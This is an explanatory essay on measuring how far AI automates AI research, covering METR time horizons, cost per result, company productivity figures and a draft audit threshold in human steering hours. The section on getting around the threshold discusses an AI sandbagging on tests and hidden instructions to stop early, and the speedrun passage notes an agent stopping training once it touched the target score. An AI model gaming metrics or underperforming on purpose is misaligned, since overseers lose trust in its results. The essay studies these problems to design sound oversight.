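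The human times are least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most for autonomy. In January, METR (2026) reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR later warned on its results page that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and the November update added longer ones. METR's averages also include only the people who succeeded. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the horizon estimates themselves.

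Equal multiples of the horizon don't represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI, but beyond that, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Similarly, cutting hours per result from 40 to 20 could be much easier than cutting them from 2 to 1.

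### Money per result

The cost of running the AI becomes more important as human hours fall. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution in FrontierMath Erdős costs roughly $10,000. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, so leaving out the failures would make a solution look more than forty times cheaper.

The spending limit also affects how many solutions count. GPT-6 Astra had no published price at the time, so the team calculated its cost at an older model's rates, which were about half of what OpenAI later charged. When they corrected the figures, they dropped a third solution because its actual cost, $405, exceeded the limit. Further attempts with larger budgets brought the number of solved problems to five, for more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem, and 63 remained unsolved.

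Adamczewski suggests that $10,000 may be modest for an important open problem, and a mathematician's salary for a few months would be much more. But the $10,000 covers only the AI. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who selected the problems, also reviewed 18 of the formal statements and wrote informal explanations of the solutions. He and Adamczewski describe those explanations as placeholders until experts can write full papers, and say the work of understanding the solutions "has only begun". They don't report Bloom's hours. If experts needed 40 hours per solution at $150 an hour, their time would add $6,000 per solution.

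Cost per result varies too much between problem sets for direct comparison. In First Proof's third round, a basic setup, which called GPT-6 Astra once per problem, passed on seven problems for $36, or about $5 each. ProofCouncil passed on nine for $1,888, or about $210 each. The First Proof problems already had short human solutions, whereas the Erdős problems had none. The cost will also fall when computing gets cheaper, even if the AI needs as much help as before.

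### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes.

METR first estimated what an improvement costs when people do the work. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records took 142 hours in total. Those records had a combined gain of 9.8%, so each 1% took about 14 hours. Failed ideas took up most of that time. One contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days, and only one worked. METR also had an AI judge estimate the effort behind every record, then raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. It settled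 on about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

This human figure is also a count of hours per result, and it depends on the same decisions about which hours to count. METR left out about 500 more hours that one contributor had spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over that contributor's 18 records, those hours would add 28 hours to each, more than the 24-hour average that the two contributors reported for the six records.

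METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, for model use and computing, to improve on a record from March 2026. When METR reran the solutions from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, their apparent gains turned out to be noise, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon, with a real gain of about 1.5%, and its $3,300 would buy 22 hours of human work. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300.

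The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the changes made by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 good enough to merge. The rejected changes included stopping training as soon as the model being trained touched the target score. The mergeable changes accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only those changes, Opus 4.8 gained about 0.9%, which would take a person 14 hours, and GPT-5.5 gained 0.5%, which would take 8 hours. METR's horizons don't include this adjustment or the time people spent rerunning and reviewing the agents' work.

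The horizons also depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR notes that the ranking of the models is more stable than the dollar amounts, although the ranking reverses in the first row, where the gap is $40. Both models are now well behind the best, so current horizons are probably longer. The method suits work with a single score that improves in small, regular steps, which much research lacks.

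A laboratory should switch its spending from agents to people before it reaches the horizon. Agents find their best improvements early, and after that each extra dollar spent on them buys less than a dollar spent on a person's work. Running the same agent again doesn't help much if it can find only certain kinds of improvement and has already found them.

The expenditure horizon is the budget at which people catch up with agents, so it exists only as long as agents fall behind people at large budgets. If agents stopped falling behind, METR would instead report how much an agent has to spend for each further 1%. METR says that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions, including those in many AI companies' safety policies.

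## Reading company figures and setting thresholds

To judge how autonomous AI research has become, outsiders mostly have to rely on figures that AI companies choose and publish. Most of these figures are ratios, so a reader can ask what the company counted in the numerator and the denominator, and which human hours it left out of both.

### OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than 1 before June. This ratio measures agent use, though readers could easily mistake it for a measure of output.

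The numerator is agent runtime, converted into eight-hour days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates 24.8 hours of runtime, or 3.1 eight-hour days, for each human workday. This is summed across all agents running at the same time, including those that other agents started. The denominator covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. If half of them did all the work with agents, the ratio for that half would be 6.2.

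Neither number depends on what the agents produced. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast and gave them the same work, the ratio would fall from 3.1 to about 1.6. If the agents spent more hours repeating failed attempts, it would rise. The human workday is also a single block of time, so it could be mostly steering, review or work unrelated to AI.

OpenAI has since reused the figure in an article for business customers about work that becomes worth doing as AI improves. A customer could easily take "3.1 agent-workdays of effort" to mean the output of three extra researchers.

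Other figures in the September report have similar limits. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, which measures spending. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing capacity had also grown, and anyone who stops running experiments presumably drops out of the denominator. OpenAI acknowledges that the easiest figures to collect are hard to interpret. It also expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

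The best sign of saved human time in the report may be that attendance at office hours fell during 2026. Several teams held these sessions to help researchers fix their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. The decline probably saved time for both the people asking and the people answering, but we can't tell from attendance how many hours.

### Interventions in successful tasks

OpenAI also reports that over the previous six months, more than half of successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. The hours are estimates of how long a person would need to do the task. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

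This figure is much closer to a measure of autonomy, but its denominator contains only successes. Suppose people give an AI 100 tasks. It completes 30 without help and could complete another 40 if someone corrected it along the way.

| | People correct the struggling runs | People abandon the struggling runs |
|---|---|---|
| Successes without help | 30 | 30 |
| Successes after an intervention | 40 | 0 |
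| Share of successes with an intervention | 57% | 0% |

The AI is the same in both columns, but a company whose staff gave up sooner would report a lower intervention rate, which would make its AI seem more autonomous. Readers could see the difference in the overall success rate, which would fall from 70% to 30%, so the two figures should appear together.

The figure leaves out the hours spent on setup, review and verification, and on steering the tasks that failed. It also averages over six months in which the AI was improving, so the rate at the end may have been lower. Still, it is good evidence that people were doing a lot of the steering on tasks that would take a person less than a day.

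OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern" and aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intervention rate is consistent with the first claim, because OpenAI defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up very little of its agents' output, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). But a one-paragraph plan can determine a month of work, so the share of tokens can't show who made the important decisions.

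### Eight times as much merged code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Anthropic attributes the rise largely to Claude writing code while engineers direct and review it.

The numerator counts lines of code, so repairs increase it. If Claude writes 1,000 lines and then another 600 to fix them, the engineer has merged 1,600. The denominator counts active contributors, meaning people who wrote merged code in the previous twelve months. If people who rarely code stopped coding, the average would rise even if nobody else worked any faster. Neither number includes how many hours people worked or how many of those hours they spent reading the code.

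Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The size of the overstatement depends on what share of research is coding.

### Kwa's estimate of uplift

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much more research Anthropic's staff were producing. He said the assumptions and conclusion were his own opinion and that others at METR disagreed.

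His simplest model divides a researcher's work into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results:

research output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes it was half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He also assumes that AI gives no help with the other work. In this model people keep dividing their time in the same way, so the amount of other work stays the same. If code output rises by a factor *M*, then

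uplift = *M*^*β* = √8 ≈ 2.8

The uplift in this formula depends heavily on *β*, the share of researchers' time spent coding, which has not been measured. The uplift would be 1.9 if coding took 30% of their time and 4.3 if it took 70%. It exceeds 2 only if coding took more than a third.

Kwa then relaxed the assumption that people keep dividing their time the same way. People will move time away from coding if extra code is of little use without more of the other work, and towards coding if code can replace much of that work.

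| How easily code replaces other work (elasticity of substitution) | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the simple model) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because eightfold code output fits only certain combinations of coding speed and time spent coding. Either AI has made coding extremely fast and people spend little time on it, or it has made coding moderately fast and they spend most of their time on it. A record of how Anthropic's staff now divide their time would show which row is closest.

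Kwa points out that this stability is partly luck, because the assumption barely changes the uplift when code output has risen about 7.4 times. At a twentyfold rise, moving between the second and fourth rows would change the uplift from 3.4 to 6.0.

### Objections to the estimate

AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers worked on tasks both with and without AI, and their code was between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they used it. Kwa's central estimate is 1.8, which he calls sketchy. Dividing by it reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. When he uses this figure in a version of the model in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the uplift is 1.8 to 2.1, compared with 2.3 to 2.7 without the correction.

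Kwa replies that the timing doesn't fit. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was writing most of it. It then rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, and he has seen no sign that the newer models are much wordier. But he concedes that researchers with very fast AI may no longer have time to read its code, which could make the code longer still. If so, part of the apparent uplift would come from skipping review.

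A second objection is that much of the new code may be barely useful. This is the same task substitution that inflates baselines. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. He replies that extra code already has diminishing value in the model. He also argues that such code can't be worthless, because if AI makes people less than 25 times as fast at writing it, it should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much, per unit of time, as the code they would otherwise write by hand.

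That reply assumes people spend their time sensibly, and the third objection is that they may not. They may code more because it has become fun or the company encourages it. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Kwa attributes part of that mistake to inexperience with AI. Anthropic's staff are experienced with it, and he expects poor use of time to be a secondary influence there. He admits the problem probably grows as AI becomes more powerful.

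Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. He thinks the uplift could be below 2 only if at least one of these problems were very large and AI helped little with anything except code. If AI made non-coding work just 1.3 times as fast, the simple model would give 3.2 instead of 2.8. His case for an uplift above 2 is reasonable, but it depends on quantities that only Anthropic can measure. The company could settle much of the argument by having people review random samples of merged code from 2024 and 2026 and publishing how much of each year's code was useful.

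### METR's assessment of Anthropic

When researchers work faster, AI progress speeds up by less, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa quotes a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.8 speeds up research by about 1.8 times. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of 3.5.

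Outcome measures avoid this calculation by looking at how fast the models improve. The most detailed attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

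METR's access was limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding covers well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and gradable results. Part of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

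| Estimate | Rate of improvement, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The third row shows that the choice of method matters more, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A fairly slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was.

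Outsiders can't reproduce the main figure from public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. He says that with public models alone, a reader could argue for a single jump in early 2026 and no lasting change in the trend.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, but thought other non-AI factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that the staff had no consensus on AI's share.

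In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Research as a whole may also speed up by less than that, since people can set up experiments 12 times as fast and still have to wait for them to run.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state where redactions affected its conclusions, but readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the overall estimate or the 80%. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The assessment is better evidence than a company's own estimate because METR set its own methods and had no fee at stake, but another group could not repeat it.

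### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, contain a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
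2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

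METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed its "early warning threshold" by then. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally and hadn't seen the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing said the company "may imminently meet" it.

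The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, which is too wide to settle the disagreement. The baseline is also uncertain, because METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered. If that rate was a quarter higher than METR's average, a doubling by METR's measure would be a 1.6-fold increase by Anthropic's.

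Anthropic also wrote the threshold, estimates whether it has been met, and can change it. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

Surveying staff doesn't provide a firmer test. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence.

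### A draft threshold in human hours

A threshold based on human hours could use tasks that an outside auditor owns, so the auditor could publish the result without revealing how the company trains its models. The version below follows the hours-per-result method. Its numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would need to set the actual ones after trials with existing models.

| Part | Draft rule |
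|---|---|
| Task set | The auditor keeps 200 unpublished AI research tasks that would each take a person 20 to 80 hours without AI. For each new model, the auditor draws 40 at random and never uses them again. |
| Model | The company submits the most capable model its research staff can use, within 14 days of giving them access. |
| Maximum steering | The company meets the threshold if at least 20 tasks end in accepted results and people spend at most 1 hour on setup and steering per accepted result, including failed attempts. |
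| Minimum verification | Someone from outside the team spends at least 4 hours checking each submitted result against a written list. |
| Defect limit | The auditor rechecks every accepted result and removes those with serious defects from the count. If there are more than 10%, the company may not rely on the model's unsteered work until a new sample passes. |
| Audit | The auditor sees all logs and publishes the hours, accepted results and defects. |
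| Consequence | For 90 days, the company stops using that model, or any model of similar ability, to develop later ones. It may not move the computing power to other work on more capable AI. |

Suppose a model completes 24 of the 40 tasks with 18 hours of setup and steering, or 45 minutes per result. The auditor finds serious defects in two results, or 8%, which is within the limit. Dividing the 18 hours among the remaining 22 results gives about 49 minutes each. The company has met the threshold and has to pause.

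Verifying 40 results and doing the 24 rechecks, at four hours each, takes 256 hours, or about six and a half weeks of one person's work. That is little time for a company with hundreds of researchers.

With only 40 tasks, luck still affects the result. A model that can complete 60% of such tasks would complete at least 20 about 93% of the time, and one that can complete 40% would do so about 13% of the time. A regulator who wanted fewer mistakes could use more tasks or repeat the test when a result was close.

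The last part of the consequence is there because a rule that paused only one model could leave the amount of AI development almost unchanged. Security restrictions on OpenAI's Astra model came into force on 7 August, and in the following week the computing power for Astra-class training work fell by 59%. OpenAI found that increased work on other models offset about 85% of that drop.

### How a company could get around it

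A company that advertises its AI wants human hours to look low, but this threshold would reverse that incentive because low hours trigger a pause. The auditor therefore has to guard against unnecessary human work as well as hidden human work.

**Relabelled time.** In the example, staff could record 12 hours of reading output as steering. The total would rise from 18 hours to 30, or 1.25 hours for each of the 24 results, and the company would avoid the pause. The auditor can prevent this by also running every task with no human messages after the initial instructions. Any result accepted from those runs would count as having taken no steering, whatever the timesheets showed. If the limit were used to grant permission instead, a company would have the opposite motive and might record steering as review.

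A company could stay below 20 by leaving results unchecked, because unchecked results don't count as accepted, or by telling its reviewers to reject good work. Any result the company hasn't checked within 30 days should therefore count as accepted until the auditor decides, and the auditor should also recheck some of the rejected results.

A company could hide instructions in the system's settings for the AI to stop early or ask for help it doesn't need. A company that wanted to appear more advanced could hide hints there. The auditor should write the starting instructions and keep every message the AI receives, including those from other agents. In Hickey's project, nearly 12 hours of input labelled as human had come from an agent.

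A complete log won't reveal that an AI is holding back if nobody told it to. The auditor would have to compare the AI's test results with its ordinary work for the company. If the AI often completes similar tasks for staff without steering but fails them in the test, the test result isn't credible.

This comparison requires access inside the company, and the terms of that access matter. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, although it made no redactions. For the November assessment, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. A threshold requires stronger terms than either. The auditor should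 be free to publish the verdict and the totals, and a company's refusal to provide logs should count as meeting the threshold.

### Faster research with many human hours

The most serious objection to the draft, which better auditing can't resolve, is that AI could speed up research enormously while people continued to work on it full-time.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who each work 40 hours a week, and each accepted result takes 50 human hours. They produce 800 results a week. If better AI cuts the time per result to 5 hours, they produce 8,000 a week with the same total human hours. Research would be going ten times as fast without meeting the threshold, because even if all 5 hours were setup and steering, the figure would still be five times the limit.

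This may resemble the present situation. Cotra estimates that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by about 10 times to sustain a doubling of overall progress. Cotra reasons that progress comes partly from larger training runs, so methods have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Those improvements depend about equally on labour and on computing for experiments, so labour has to speed up by the square of this factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing.

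Greenblatt's formula requires an uplift of only 3.5 for a doubling. Its exponent for labour is close to Cotra's, so most of the gap comes from her allowance for larger training runs and for ideas running out. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. But on either calculation, people could still be working as many hours as before. In a related criticism, METR faulted Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

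A regulator could raise the steering limit so that the threshold takes effect earlier. With a limit of 5 hours per result, the company in the example would meet the threshold. But the rule would then also cover AI that still depends on people for much of the work. A single limit also can't distinguish a company whose research is ten times as fast from one that has only become good at the auditor's tasks.

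### Hours, outcomes or both

Human hours are the better measure if the worry is that people will lose control of the research. Before a company has used an AI to build anything, a test can show that the AI no longer needs direction. An auditor who owns the test tasks doesn't need to see the company's training methods. The measure also changes when AI becomes more autonomous, even if a shortage of computing power keeps progress slow.

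Outcome measures are better if the worry is that AI will improve faster than governments and safety researchers can respond. They detect acceleration whatever its cause, even if every researcher still works a full week. They also don't require timesheets, and staff can't change the result by recording time spent steering AI as something else.

But an outcome measure comes late because, as METR pointed out in its July note on the expenditure horizon, people can observe faster progress only after a model already has the new abilities. They must then separate AI's contribution from those of human researchers and computing power. METR could only guess at this split for Anthropic, even after eleven weeks inside the company.

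The two measures fail in different circumstances, so a rule should use both:

| | Progress less than twice the earlier rate | Progress at least twice the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Steering above the limit** | Keep reporting both figures | Pause for an outside audit of the cause |
| **Steering at or below the limit** | Pause for an outside audit of control and defects | Pause for 90 days, and resume only with the regulator's agreement |

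If either measure can trigger a pause, there will be more false alarms. If each has a 10% chance of a false alarm and their errors are independent, at least one false alarm would occur 19% of the time. The first pause should therefore be short. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and an auditor with four people could finish the 256 hours of checking in that time. A mistaken 90-day pause would require both measures to be wrong at once, which would happen about 1% of the time.
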